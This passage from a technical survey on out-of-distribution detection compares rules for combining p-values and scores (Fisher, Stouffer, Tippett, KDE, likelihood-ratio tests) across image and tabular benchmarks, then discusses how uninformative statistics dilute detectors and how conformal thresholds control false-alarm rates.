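Stouffer's method responds most strongly to two mildly unusual values. But it lets a very ordinary value cancel an extreme one, because a p-value of 0.90 becomes a positive Gaussian value. Fisher's method allows little cancellation, because the logarithm of a p-value can't rise above zero.

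### No rule is best against every outlier

Suppose a detector has 10 independent statistics, each converted to a Gaussian value. One kind of outlier shifts a single statistic by 3 standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged. Another kind shifts all 10 by 1 standard deviation. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the rules detect the following shares of each kind.

| Outlier | Stouffer | Fisher | Tippett |
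|---|---|---|---|
| One statistic shifts by 3 | 24% | about 49% | 68% |
| All 10 shift by 1 | 94% | about 90% | 45% |

If the designer knew how the outliers were distributed, the best test at a given false-alarm rate would, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, threshold the likelihood ratio, which is the density of the statistics on normal data divided by their density on outliers. When the statistics are Gaussian values z₁, …, z_m and outliers shift their means by μ₁, …, μ_m, this is the same as thresholding the weighted sum μ₁z₁ + … + μ_m z_m. Equal shifts give Stouffer's method, and if only one shift is nonzero, the test uses that statistic alone. The best weights therefore depend on the outliers, which the designer hasn't seen.

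*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) uses the same lemma to find, for each common rule, a setting where that rule is the most powerful. Birnbaum concluded in 1954 that the choice depends on the kinds of tests, though he found Fisher's method somewhat more evenly sensitive than the other methods.

Bergamin and colleagues chose Fisher's method partly because it is asymptotically optimal for independent tests. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) explains that "optimal" here refers to Bahadur efficiency, which measures how fast the combined p-value shrinks as each test receives more data. When a detector judges one input at a time, its tests never receive more data, so this optimality gives little reason to choose Fisher's method.

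### What dependence does

Fisher's chi-squared distribution holds only for independent p-values. Suppose a designer includes the same statistic twice and sets the threshold from the chi-squared table for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector will flag 3.6% of normal inputs, and with 10 copies of the statistic it will flag 15%.

Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, use a correction that Brown proposed in 1975. It replaces the standard distribution with a chi-squared variable multiplied by c and with k′ degrees of freedom, where

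c = Var(X²) / (2 E[X²]) and k′ = 2 E[X²]² / Var(X²).

The correction for dependence treats Fisher's statistic X² as c times a chi-squared variable with k′ degrees of freedom, and estimates c and k′ from normal data. For two identical statistics, X² has a mean of 4 and a variance of 16, so c and k′ are both 2, which is exactly right. The correction makes the p-values meaningful again, but as Dadalto and colleagues note, it doesn't change the order of the scores or the AUROC. A duplicated statistic still has twice the influence it should, as it would in a sum of log densities.

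Layers of a neural network are a common source of dependent statistics. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, computed an input's distance to its 50th-nearest training example at several layers of a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They converted the distances to p-values and compared several rules for combining them, including the Cauchy combination, which averages tan((0.5 − pⱼ)π) and was designed to give accurate p-values when the statistics are dependent. The table shows averages over five outlier datasets.

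| Method | Outliers accepted when about 95% of normal images pass | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 24.1% | 0.958 |
| Fisher | 7.5% | 0.969 |
| Cauchy | 9.5% | 0.978 |

Fisher's method accepted fewer outliers than the Cauchy combination on all five datasets, but had a lower AUROC on all five. Their ROC curves could cross, but the choice of threshold may be a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues describe setting Fisher's threshold from the chi-squared distribution. With correlated layers, that threshold would reject more than 5% of normal images, and more outliers too.

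The gain also depended on the statistic. When Li and colleagues combined maximum softmax probabilities from five exits of another network, the share of accepted outliers fell only from 50.2% to 48.8%, and it rose on SVHN.

### Fisher's method against KDE on the same statistics

Bergamin and colleagues compared the two approaches by combining typicality and the score statistic from each model, once by Fisher's method and once by adding KDE log densities, as in DoSE. They tested five models on each of three pairs of datasets. CIFAR-100, the hardest set of outliers, contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but with different classes. These are some of the AUROCs for single images.

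| Model | Training data → test data | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher | KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ (dropout) | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
| Glow (Adam) | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| PixelCNN++ (second model) | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| Hierarchical VAE | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
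| Glow (RMSProp) | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

Fisher's method had a higher AUROC than the KDE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Bergamin and colleagues attribute this to its use of the known direction. A KDE also penalises normal images with unusually low score statistics, so these images account for some of the allowed false alarms.

The KDE's steep tails may also matter. For three of the five FashionMNIST models, the KDE's AUROC was within 0.001 of the AUROC of the score statistic alone, as if typicality added nothing. If many outliers have score statistics beyond the training range, the KDE's very large penalties there would outweigh any evidence from typicality. Combining p-values limits how much one statistic can dominate the combined score.

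Many of the differences are small compared with the effect of retraining. When Bergamin and colleagues trained the hierarchical VAE five times on CIFAR-10, Fisher's method averaged 0.884 on SVHN and the KDE 0.852, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.019. On CIFAR-100 the KDE averaged 0.599 and Fisher's method 0.592. For hierarchical VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, the KDE is ahead in the paper's main table, but Fisher's method is ahead in an appendix table with different figures. Over five retrained models, the KDE averaged 0.938 and Fisher's method 0.922, which is consistent with the main table.

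The KDE also tended to do better when one statistic performed near chance or when outliers had unusually low values of it. The comparison favours p-values when the designer can be confident about which direction indicates an outlier. It provides little evidence about statistics such as DoSE's Jacobian term, for which either a high or a low value may be suspicious.

Bergamin and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of the two p-values, 2p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂), which suits dependent tests better. It usually did worse than Fisher's method, as they expected, because the two statistics appeared to be independent.

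### A likelihood ratio test with unknown shifts

Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, tried to improve on the classical rules by estimating the unknown shifts from the input itself. They assume that the Gaussian values are independent with standard deviation 1, that they average 0 on normal data, and that on outliers every average is at most −ε. For each new input, the test chooses the shifts that make its values most likely, subject to this limit, and then computes the likelihood ratio. The result is a sum with one term per statistic:

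−z²/2 if z ≤ −ε, and εz + ε²/2 otherwise.

A low total suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. Very unusual values count by their squares, and ordinary values can offset them only slightly because ε is small. Reehorst and Schniter set ε to 0.25 throughout. For the three pairs of p-values in the earlier table, the test gives −2.14, −2.42 and −4.42, which ranks them in the same order as Fisher's method.

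The statistics came from networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, such as crops. Six kinds of score, each computed at four rotations, gave 24 statistics per image. Reehorst and Schniter compared the rules on whole datasets and also with one CIFAR-10 class at a time left out as the outliers. The table gives average AUROCs.

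| Rule | CIFAR-10 against other datasets | SVHN against other datasets | One CIFAR-10 class left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.824 |
| Fisher | 0.967 | 0.993 | 0.815 |
| Stouffer | 0.967 | 0.992 | 0.818 |
| Simes | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.817 |
| Minimum | 0.955 | 0.988 | 0.816 |

The new test was best on average, but in the dataset comparisons its lead over Fisher's method was negligible. The minimum trailed by more in detection rate than in AUROC. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 79.2% of outliers, while Fisher's method and the likelihood ratio each detected 86.2%. The best rule also depended on which class was missing. When cars were missing, the minimum scored 0.641 and Stouffer's method 0.585, but when dogs were missing, the minimum scored 0.799 and Stouffer's method 0.851.

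The choice of rule mattered more in a comparison with CSI, an existing detector that adds and multiplies 12 scores after scaling them by their averages. Reehorst and Schniter kept the 12 scores and changed only the rule for combining them. The detection rate at 5% false alarms rose from 75.0% to 84.7% with SVHN as the normal data, but only from 80.4% to 81.6% with CIFAR-10.

Since the 24 statistics were unlikely to be independent, Reehorst and Schniter also tried a version of the test that used the statistics' covariance matrix. This lowered the average AUROC from 0.968 to 0.931 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.993 to 0.979 on SVHN. Using the covariance gives more weight to directions in which normal data vary little, and in their experiments those directions tended to be the least useful for detecting outliers. So accurately modeling how the statistics depend on each other for normal inputs can still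 make a detector worse, if the outliers mostly differ along directions in which normal inputs already vary.

### Fourteen detectors on ImageNet

Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 existing detectors for ImageNet classifiers and tested them on eight collections of outliers, including unfamiliar plants and textures. They used normal images to convert each detector's output to a p-value. These are average AUROCs for two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer.

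| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.898 | 0.961 |
| Stouffer | 0.896 | 0.960 |
| Simes | 0.892 | 0.960 |
| Tippett | 0.885 | 0.955 |
| Largest p-value | 0.865 | 0.912 |
| Best single detector | 0.884 | 0.968 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.696 | 0.968 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best single detector for the transformer and the worst for the ResNet. Fisher's method did well with both networks. For the ResNet, it ranked fourth or better on all eight collections, though rarely first. Using the largest p-value did badly because it flags an input only if every detector gives it a low p-value.

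P-values accounted for only a small part of the gain. Dadalto and colleagues also standardised each detector's output, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and averaged the results. This scored 0.893 on the ResNet, 0.005 below Fisher's method and above the best single detector. These detectors all have a known direction, which an average can use, as p-values can.

They also tested every subset of the detectors. The best set of four scored 0.914 on the ResNet, but finding it required outliers. The best subsets differed between easy and hard outliers, and removing the weakest detector didn't always help.

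### The minimum across three encoders

Tippett's method should do best when each kind of outlier affects only one statistic. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) bases a detector on that idea, using three pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. The encoders are CLIP, trained on images and their captions; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and ResNet-50, trained to classify images.

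The detector works in four steps.

1. Train two diffusion models on each encoder's outputs for normal images, one with the outputs standardised and one without.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of a new image under each of the six models, and convert it to a p-value using held-out normal images.
3. For each encoder, take the smaller of its two p-values. This minimum is no longer uniform on normal data, so convert it to a new p-value by counting again.
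4. Take the smallest of the three results, and flag the image if it falls below a threshold set on held-out images.

The second conversion in step 3 matters because the minimum of two independent p-values averages 1/3, whereas a single p-value averages 1/2. Here the two log-likelihoods had a rank correlation of about 0.92, so the minimum of their p-values would be much closer to uniform. Counting corrects for the minimum's actual distribution without assuming independence.

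With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the encoders failed on different outliers. The table shows AUROCs for one model from each encoder and for the combination. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 photographs with changes such as blur and noise.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
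| Combined by the minimum | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

Each encoder beat the combination on its own speciality, but the combination had no serious weakness. Bhuyan could partly predict the specialities without using outliers, by blurring normal images and adding noise to them. The resulting drop in log-likelihood ranked the six models in the same order as their AUROCs on the corrupted images. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only six models, and the blur and noise resemble the corruptions in the test.

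Bhuyan proves that the minimum detects at least as many outliers as any single encoder at the same threshold. This result is of limited use because the minimum also raises more false alarms at that threshold. With three independent p-values and a threshold of 0.05, it would flag 14% of normal inputs. Reducing this to 5% requires a threshold of 0.017, which would miss outliers whose smallest p-value lies between 0.017 and 0.05.

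Adding an encoder to the combination can lower the AUROC, as Bhuyan found by removing one encoder at a time. Without ResNet-50, the AUROC rose from 0.951 to 0.963 on SVHN and from 0.943 to 0.953 on CIFAR-100, though it fell from 0.961 to 0.834 on corrupted images. Combining encoders reduced the AUROC much more when CIFAR-100 was the normal data. CLIP alone scored 0.903 on SVHN, while the combination scored 0.806, because the other two encoders detected the house numbers poorly.

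Bhuyan chose the minimum over Fisher's method, reasoning that one encoder usually dominates, but didn't test Fisher's method on the same p-values. The specialisation in the table makes the choice plausible. The minimum did worse than Fisher's method on most datasets in experiments by Reehorst and Schniter and by Dadalto and colleagues, where many statistics measured similar things.

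## What happens when some statistics are uninformative or misleading?

A designer with no outliers to test on will probably include some statistics that don't help. An uninformative statistic has the same distribution for normal and OOD inputs, so it adds only noise to the combined score. A misleading statistic does more harm, because OOD inputs get more typical values on it than normal inputs do.

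### Adding useless statistics to DoSE

Morningstar and colleagues measured how much uninformative statistics hurt DoSE, using a VAE trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST digits. With its usual five statistics, DoSE had an AUROC of 0.998. For each test image, whether it showed clothing or a digit, they drew extra numbers T from a standard Gaussian distribution and added the log density of each number, −T²/2 − log √(2π), to the image's score. With 10,000 of these uninformative statistics, the AUROC fell by about 1%. With 300,000, it fell by 0.04, but DoSE still beat the best competing method in their comparison, which had an AUROC of 0.950.

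Morningstar and colleagues also simulated the worst possible misleading statistic, on which every digit gets the highest available log density, −log √(2π). Far fewer of these were needed to cause damage. Roughly 80 to 100 visibly damaged the KDE version of DoSE, and about 300 pushed it below the rival methods. About 20 were enough to damage the one-class SVM. They concluded that "there may not be a strong need to carefully choose statistics".

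The experiment is too narrow to support that advice in general, because it covers only one pair of datasets, on which DoSE is almost perfect. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DoSE's AUROC starts at 0.569, so there is much less signal to lose.

Morningstar and colleagues also scored the noise by its true density, which a designer would have to estimate. A KDE fitted to heavy-tailed noise could do more harm than the true density. If 1,000 noise statistics followed Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and the designer fitted each KDE to 60,000 values, about 1 normal input in 30 would fall outside the training range on at least one statistic. The KDE's steep tails would often subtract more than 1,000 nats from such an input's score. These inputs alone would account for all the false alarms allowed at a rate of 1%.

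The paper describes adding terms to finished scores rather than refitting the detector. Refitting would matter little for a sum of separate Gaussian log densities, but a real one-class SVM would have to be fitted in the extra dimensions. If the same terms were added to the SVM's scores, the figure of 20 also depends on an arbitrary scale, because SVM scores are not in nats. Doubling every SVM score would leave the ranking unchanged but roughly double the number of misleading terms needed to overturn it.

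### Why the size of the gap matters

Let g be the average score of normal inputs minus the average score of OOD inputs, and let v be the sum of the two groups' score variances. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the AUROC is about Φ(g/√v), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

The log density of a Gaussian noise statistic has a variance of 0.5, because T² has a variance of 2 and the score contains half of T². The AUROC compares a normal input with an OOD input, and both scores receive n noise terms. Together these terms add n to the variance but leave the gap unchanged:

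AUROC ≈ Φ( g / √(v + n) ).

A worst-case misleading statistic also narrows the gap. An OOD input gets the peak log density, while a normal input averages half a nat less. Only the normal input's score varies, so n misleading terms give

AUROC ≈ Φ( (g − n/2) / √(v + n/2) ).

The table applies these formulas to two detectors that both start with an AUROC of 0.998. One has a gap of 5 nats and the other a gap of 500.

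| Statistics added | Gap of 5 nats | Gap of 500 nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 10 uninformative | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| 100 uninformative | 0.689 | 0.998 |
| 10,000 uninformative | 0.520 | 0.994 |
| 10 misleading | 0.500 | 0.998 |
| 100 misleading | 0.000 | 0.995 |

The AUROC before adding noise therefore doesn't predict how well a detector will withstand the noise. To predict that, a designer would need to know the gap, which depends on the outliers.

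The formulas are approximations, and no single gap between digit and clothing scores reproduces all of DoSE's results. The 300,000 noise terms add a random difference with a standard deviation of about 550 nats to each comparison, so for the AUROC to stay near 0.96, a typical digit must have scored around 1,000 nats below a typical clothing image. But some pairs must have been much closer, because otherwise the standard deviation of 100 nats from 10,000 terms would have had no visible effect.

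The misleading statistics give a rough idea of how many pairs are close to changing order. Eighty of them remove 40 nats from the gap and lower the AUROC by about 1%, so about 1 pair in 100 is within 40 nats of changing order. Three hundred remove 150 nats and lower the AUROC to about 0.95, so about 1 pair in 20 is within 150 nats. These proportions suggest that 10,000 noise terms should lower the AUROC by about 0.01, as they did in the experiment.

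A KDE's steep tails easily produce gaps of 1,000 nats, so noise is less likely to hide a strong signal. The tails don't help detect an outlier whose values all lie within the training range.

How much noise an uninformative statistic adds also depends on its distribution. A uniform statistic has a constant density, so it adds no variance to a sum of log densities. An exponential statistic adds a variance of 1, twice as much as a Gaussian one.

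### One strong signal among a hundred p-values

Suppose a detector has 100 independent statistics. An input lies 5 standard deviations out in the suspicious direction on one of them, which gives a p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The other 99 are uninformative. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, giving 0.00003, so the minimum still flags the input easily.

Fisher's method dilutes the same signal. The extreme p-value adds 30.1 to Fisher's sum, and the other 99 add 198 on average, with a standard deviation of about 20. The total is typically 228, compared with an average of 200 for a normal input. Under a chi-squared distribution with 200 degrees of freedom, a total of 228 has a p-value of about 0.08. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Fisher's method would flag only about one in seven such inputs. Stouffer's method does worse because it divides the signal of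 5 by √100, which gives a typical p-value of 0.31.

Misleading statistics push one-sided p-values towards 1, which also hurts Fisher's method. For example, if one of ten statistics has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other nine are uninformative, the combined p-value is typically about 0.014. If the other nine p-values are all close to 1, it rises to 0.56. The Bonferroni-corrected minimum is 0.001 in both cases. *Too Many, Too Improbable* (2021) found a similar weakness in simulations, where Fisher's test had almost no power when few of the tests carried a signal and the other p-values were even slightly too large.

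*TFisher Tests* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2018) summarises when each rule is best. Fisher's method is best when nearly every test carries a signal. The minimum is an optimal choice for a large number of tests, n, when the share with a signal is about n^(−α), with α between 3/4 and 1. For 100 tests, that means between one and three signals, although a result for large n is only a rough guide there.

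They also study compromises that ignore large p-values. One of them, called soft thresholding, computes

W = Σ max( 0, −2 ln pⱼ + 2 ln τ ),

so only p-values below τ count, and those just below it count very little. With τ = 0.05, about 95 of the 100 statistics in the example contribute nothing. The combined p-value is typically about 0.002, much better than Fisher's 0.08 but weaker than the minimum's 0.00003. The best τ depends on how many statistics respond and how strongly. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a version that tries several values and corrects for having done so.

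Statisticians have found the same trade-off for sums of squares. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) shows that a test based on the largest |zⱼ| can perform much better than one based on Σ zⱼ² when few components carry a signal. This result applies to this family of detectors because, for Gaussian statistics, the sum of squares ranks inputs exactly as the sum of their true log densities does. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) adds that the false-alarm rate of the largest value can be controlled under any form of dependence.

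### How irrelevant dimensions hide an outlier from a joint model

One-class SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, nearest-neighbour methods and joint KDEs rely on distances between lists of statistics. Every statistic contributes to the distance, whether or not it is useful.

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, showed that irrelevant dimensions can mask an outlier. In 100-dimensional data, they placed an outlier 2 standard deviations from the mean in some dimensions and gave it ordinary random values in the others. An outlier that deviates in every dimension stands out more as dimensions are added, so they concluded that a large number of dimensions is not the main problem.

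In 100-dimensional Gaussian data, a normal point's squared distance from the centre averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14. An outlier that deviates in all 100 dimensions has a squared distance of 400. If it deviates in only five, the average is 115, about one standard deviation above normal.

A kernel doesn't remove this problem. Suppose that d whitened statistics follow independent standard Gaussians and that the detector averages the kernel over all training examples, like a one-class SVM with ν = 1. With the default kernel width, γ = 1/d, the average for an input t is proportional to

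exp( −‖t‖² / (d + 2) ).

The ranking depends only on ‖t‖², which counts noise and signal equally. With five statistics, the detector almost perfectly separates normal inputs from outliers that lie 6 standard deviations from the mean on one statistic and are ordinary on the rest. Adding 100 noise statistics lowers the AUROC to about 0.96, and adding 1,000 lowers it to about 0.71.

Separate KDEs would do much better against these outliers. With 60,000 training examples, the KDE's steep tail would put such an outlier roughly 140 nats below an average normal input, compared with 17.5 nats under the true Gaussian density. A gap of 140 nats is easy to detect despite 1,000 noise terms. The KDE would have no such advantage for an outlier only 3 standard deviations out, which is within the training range.

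### Losses in real detectors

A single weak statistic can harm a combined score more than DoSE's experiment suggests. Typicality was nearly useless for two of the five FashionMNIST models that Bergamin and colleagues tested against MNIST. The table shows the results of combining it with the score statistic for those two models.

| Model and number of images judged together | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher | KDE |
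|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (RMSProp), one image | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| Hierarchical VAE, one image | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.950 |
| Glow (RMSProp), two images | 0.619 | 0.959 | 0.919 | 0.720 |
| Hierarchical VAE, two images | 0.663 | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.989 |

For single images, both combinations did worse than the score statistic alone. With Fisher's method, adding one useless statistic lowered the Glow model's AUROC by 0.051, more than 300,000 useless statistics lowered DoSE's. A loss of this size is unsurprising, since adding pure noise of equal variance to a Gaussian statistic with an AUROC of 0.911 gives a sum with an AUROC of about 0.83. Fisher's method did somewhat better than this because it lets the noise cancel less of the signal.

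For Glow, judging two images together improved both statistics, yet the KDE's AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.720. Dilution by the weaker statistic is a poor explanation on its own, because an equally weighted sum of two independent Gaussian statistics with AUROCs of 0.619 and 0.959 would score about 0.93. Some normal pairs may have had typicality values beyond the fitted range and received huge penalties, but Bergamin and colleagues don't give a cause.

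*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) appears to contradict these results. It states that combining several scores separates normal and OOD inputs at least as well as the best single score. However, the proof compares only the average scores, not their spread. Suppose one score is 3 for every normal input and 2 for every OOD input, so it separates them perfectly. A second score is 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability, whatever the input. The product of the two scores still averages 3 for normal inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. But a normal input with a product of 0.3 now ranks below an OOD input with a product of 3.8, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

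Combining detectors can also fail because none of them is very informative. *TriScore* (2026) combined two scores based on a classifier's outputs with one based on its gradients, and tested them on ten kinds of adversarial attack. Even with the best of three combining rules, the trio's AUROC averaged only 0.632 over four networks. A stronger trio outperformed the paper's own method when combined by averaging ranks, but not with either of the other two rules.

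### Tests with irrelevant features

Research on tabular data offers a broader test, since a table's columns serve the same role as statistics. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, adds irrelevant columns that make up as much as 50% of the features. Each contains random values drawn uniformly between the minimum and maximum of a real column. Detectors trained without labels lost up to 10% of their AUROC, while those trained with full labels lost at most 5%, because labels help a model learn which columns to ignore.

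*ADGym* (2023) found a noticeable decline in deep anomaly detectors after adding 30% irrelevant features. Reducing the share to 10% helped only slightly.

In *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026) repeated the ADBench test on 46 datasets with four kinds of artificial anomaly. These are some of the average AUROCs.

| Detector | No noise | Noise ratio 0.1 | Noise ratio 0.5 |
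|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS (separate histograms) | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| LODA (histograms of random projections) | 0.847 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Isolation forest | 0.908 | 0.904 | 0.871 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.910 | 0.919 | 0.872 |
| One-class SVM | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.796 |
| DAGMM (neural network with a Gaussian mixture) | 0.822 | 0.781 | 0.639 |

HBOS, which sums separate log densities, lost nothing. LODA lost 0.047, probably because its projections mix useful columns with noise. The one-class SVM lost 0.060, which is consistent with the problem of irrelevant distances.

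The result for HBOS is less impressive than it looks, because ADBench's noise is uniform. A histogram of uniform noise has bins of about equal height, so each noise column adds nearly the same amount to every score. Gaussian or heavy-tailed noise would be a harder test. HBOS also had little detection performance to lose on anomalies that were abnormal only in how their columns depended on one another. Its AUROC on these was just 0.600 without noise, compared with 0.895 for k-nearest neighbours.

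These experiments also differ from OOD detection because the training data contained some anomalies. That may explain why a little noise improved the nearest-neighbour method. Anomalies that lie close together can make one another look normal, and random columns push them apart.

ADBench suggests selecting features without labels as a remedy, but this faces the same difficulty as choosing statistics without outliers.

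### Checks that need no outliers

A designer can still measure how vulnerable a detector is, using held-out normal inputs.

1. **Measure the noise from each statistic.** Compute its log density on the held-out inputs and find the variance. A Gaussian statistic gives about 0.5. A much larger value means that the statistic may drown out the others, often because of a few values far outside the training range.
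2. **Work out how much the statistics could hide.** Subtract each statistic's average log density from its peak. The result is the most by which an OOD input can outscore an average normal input on that statistic, or half a nat if it is Gaussian. With 20 Gaussian statistics, 19 misleading ones could together hide a deviation of up to 9.5 nats on the remaining one.
3. **Move one statistic at a time.** Take held-out inputs, set one statistic to 3, 4 or 5 standard deviations from its mean, and count how many the detector flags. Repeat this for every statistic. With a joint model, leave out any statistic that is an exact sum of others, because moving it alone creates an impossible combination that the model may flag too easily.
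4. **Add shuffled copies.** Copy a real statistic and shuffle its values among the inputs, separately for the training and held-out sets. The copy has a realistic distribution but no connection to the input. Refit the detector, reset the threshold and repeat the third check.
5. **Alter some normal inputs.** Blur images, add noise or leave out a class, and see which statistics become more typical. These are misleading for that change, but they may be the best detectors of another, so one bad result is not a sufficient reason to remove them.

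We can calculate the expected result of the third check when the statistics are independent and Gaussian. The table shows how many standard deviations from the mean an input must lie on one statistic to have a 50% chance of being flagged, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Number of statistics | Sum of true log densities | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 105 | 6.2 | 3.9 |

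If the third check shows that the sum has become insensitive to single statistics, the designer can use both the sum and the smallest p-value, giving each half of the allowed false alarms. With 105 statistics, the smallest-p-value rule would then flag an input only if at least one statistic deviates by 4.1 standard deviations or more, instead of 3.9, and the sum could still catch inputs that are mildly unusual on many statistics.

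## How are the threshold and the false-alarm rate checked?

Researchers call a detector "calibrated" if it has any of three properties. The first is that normal inputs get similar scores whether or not the model saw them in training. The second is that a detector set to flag 1% of normal inputs actually flags about 1% of them. The third, and most demanding, is that the detector's output is a true probability, so that 70% of the inputs it rates at 0.7 are outliers. A designer can check the first two with normal data alone, but the third also depends on how common outliers are and what scores they get.

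### Memorisation and DoSE's check

Morningstar and colleagues found that, unless the training procedure discouraged it, both Glow and VAEs memorised their training examples, which then looked more typical than new ones. They measured this by comparing the scores of training and held-out examples using the expected calibration error (ECE).

The ECE comes from research on classifiers. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

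ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. If a classifier is always 90% confident but right only 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.10.

Morningstar and colleagues describe their version of the ECE as measuring how consistent the scores of new normal data are with those of training data, but they don't give a formula. The standard ECE doesn't apply because DoSE's scores are not confidences and there are no correct answers to compare them with. A natural version would find the share of held-out scores below each percentile of the training scores, then average the differences between the shares and the percentiles. Without memorisation, about 20% of held-out scores should fall below the 20th percentile.

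The error was high at first. For Glow, they reduced it by penalising large weights. For the VAEs, they multiplied the rate by 100 in the training objective and halved this factor every three passes through the data, which kept the encoder's output for each input close to the prior early in training. They also spent the first pass training the decoder on codes drawn from the prior. With these measures, the error was typically about 1%.

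Even when the average error is 1%, the error at the threshold can be larger. Suppose that 2% of new normal inputs score below every training example, and that the other 98% have the same distribution of scores as the training data. The difference averages 1 percentage point over all the percentiles. But a threshold at the 1st percentile of the training scores would flag about 3% of new normal inputs instead of the intended 1%. DoSE avoids this problem by setting the threshold on held-out examples.

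A low error also doesn't show that the detector can recognise outliers, because a detector that gave every input a random score would pass the check.

### A threshold from held-out scores

The simplest threshold is the held-out score with the desired share of scores below it, but with few examples this rule flags too many normal inputs. For example, with 20 held-out scores and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the second-lowest score, because one of the 20 is below it. A new normal input is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, and it is flagged if it takes either of the lowest two. The false-alarm rate is therefore 2/21, or about 9.5%, instead of 5%.

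The conformal p-value corrects for this by counting the new input too. If low scores are suspicious and there are n held-out examples, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at or below S(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the desired false-alarm rate. With 999 held-out examples and α = 5%, it flags an input only if at most 49 held-out scores are at least as low as the input's score. The input must therefore be among the lowest 50 of 1,000, and a normal input has exactly a 5% chance of this if there are no ties. Ties can only raise the p-value and so lower the false-alarm rate.

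The argument assumes only that the held-out examples and the new normal input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The detector can compute S(x) in any way, as long as the method was fixed beforehand. The statistics can be strongly dependent or even duplicates. For instance, if a Fisher sum includes one statistic twice, ranking it against held-out sums still gives the intended false-alarm rate, while a threshold from the chi-squared table does not.

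*Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) notes that the method works for any score that can be put in order, so the score doesn't have to be a number. A designer could rank inputs by their most unusual statistic and break ties with the next most unusual one.

### How far one held-out set can be off

The 5% guarantee holds on average over all the held-out sets the designer might have drawn. The designer has only one, and its lowest scores may be unusually high or low by chance. For n held-out examples and a cut-off of α on the p-value, the realised false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 − l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

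With n = 999 and α = 5%, this is a beta distribution with parameters 50 and 950. Its mean is 5% and its standard deviation is

√( 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,001 ) = 0.0069,

or about 0.7 percentage points. In 95 of 100 cases, the realised rate would be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. It would exceed 5% nearly half the time.

Reehorst and Schniter use this distribution to choose a stricter cut-off. The designer sets a maximum false-alarm rate α and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it, then searches for the largest l for which, under the beta distribution, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. This table shows the results for α = 5% and δ = 10%.

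| Held-out examples | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate with a cut-off of 0.05 | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 percentage points | 0.020 |
| 999 | 0.7 percentage points | 0.041 |
| 9,999 | 0.2 percentage points | 0.047 |

With 99 examples, the designer has to aim for a rate of 2% to be 90% sure of staying below 5%, which could mean missing many outliers. With 9,999 examples, a target only slightly below 5% gives the same certainty.

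The detection rates that Reehorst and Schniter report for their own method don't test this guarantee, because they set those thresholds on the normal test images.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee. It adjusts the p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is within its limit at every possible cut-off at once. The designer can therefore change the cut-off later, but outliers are harder to detect.

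### Keeping the threshold data separate

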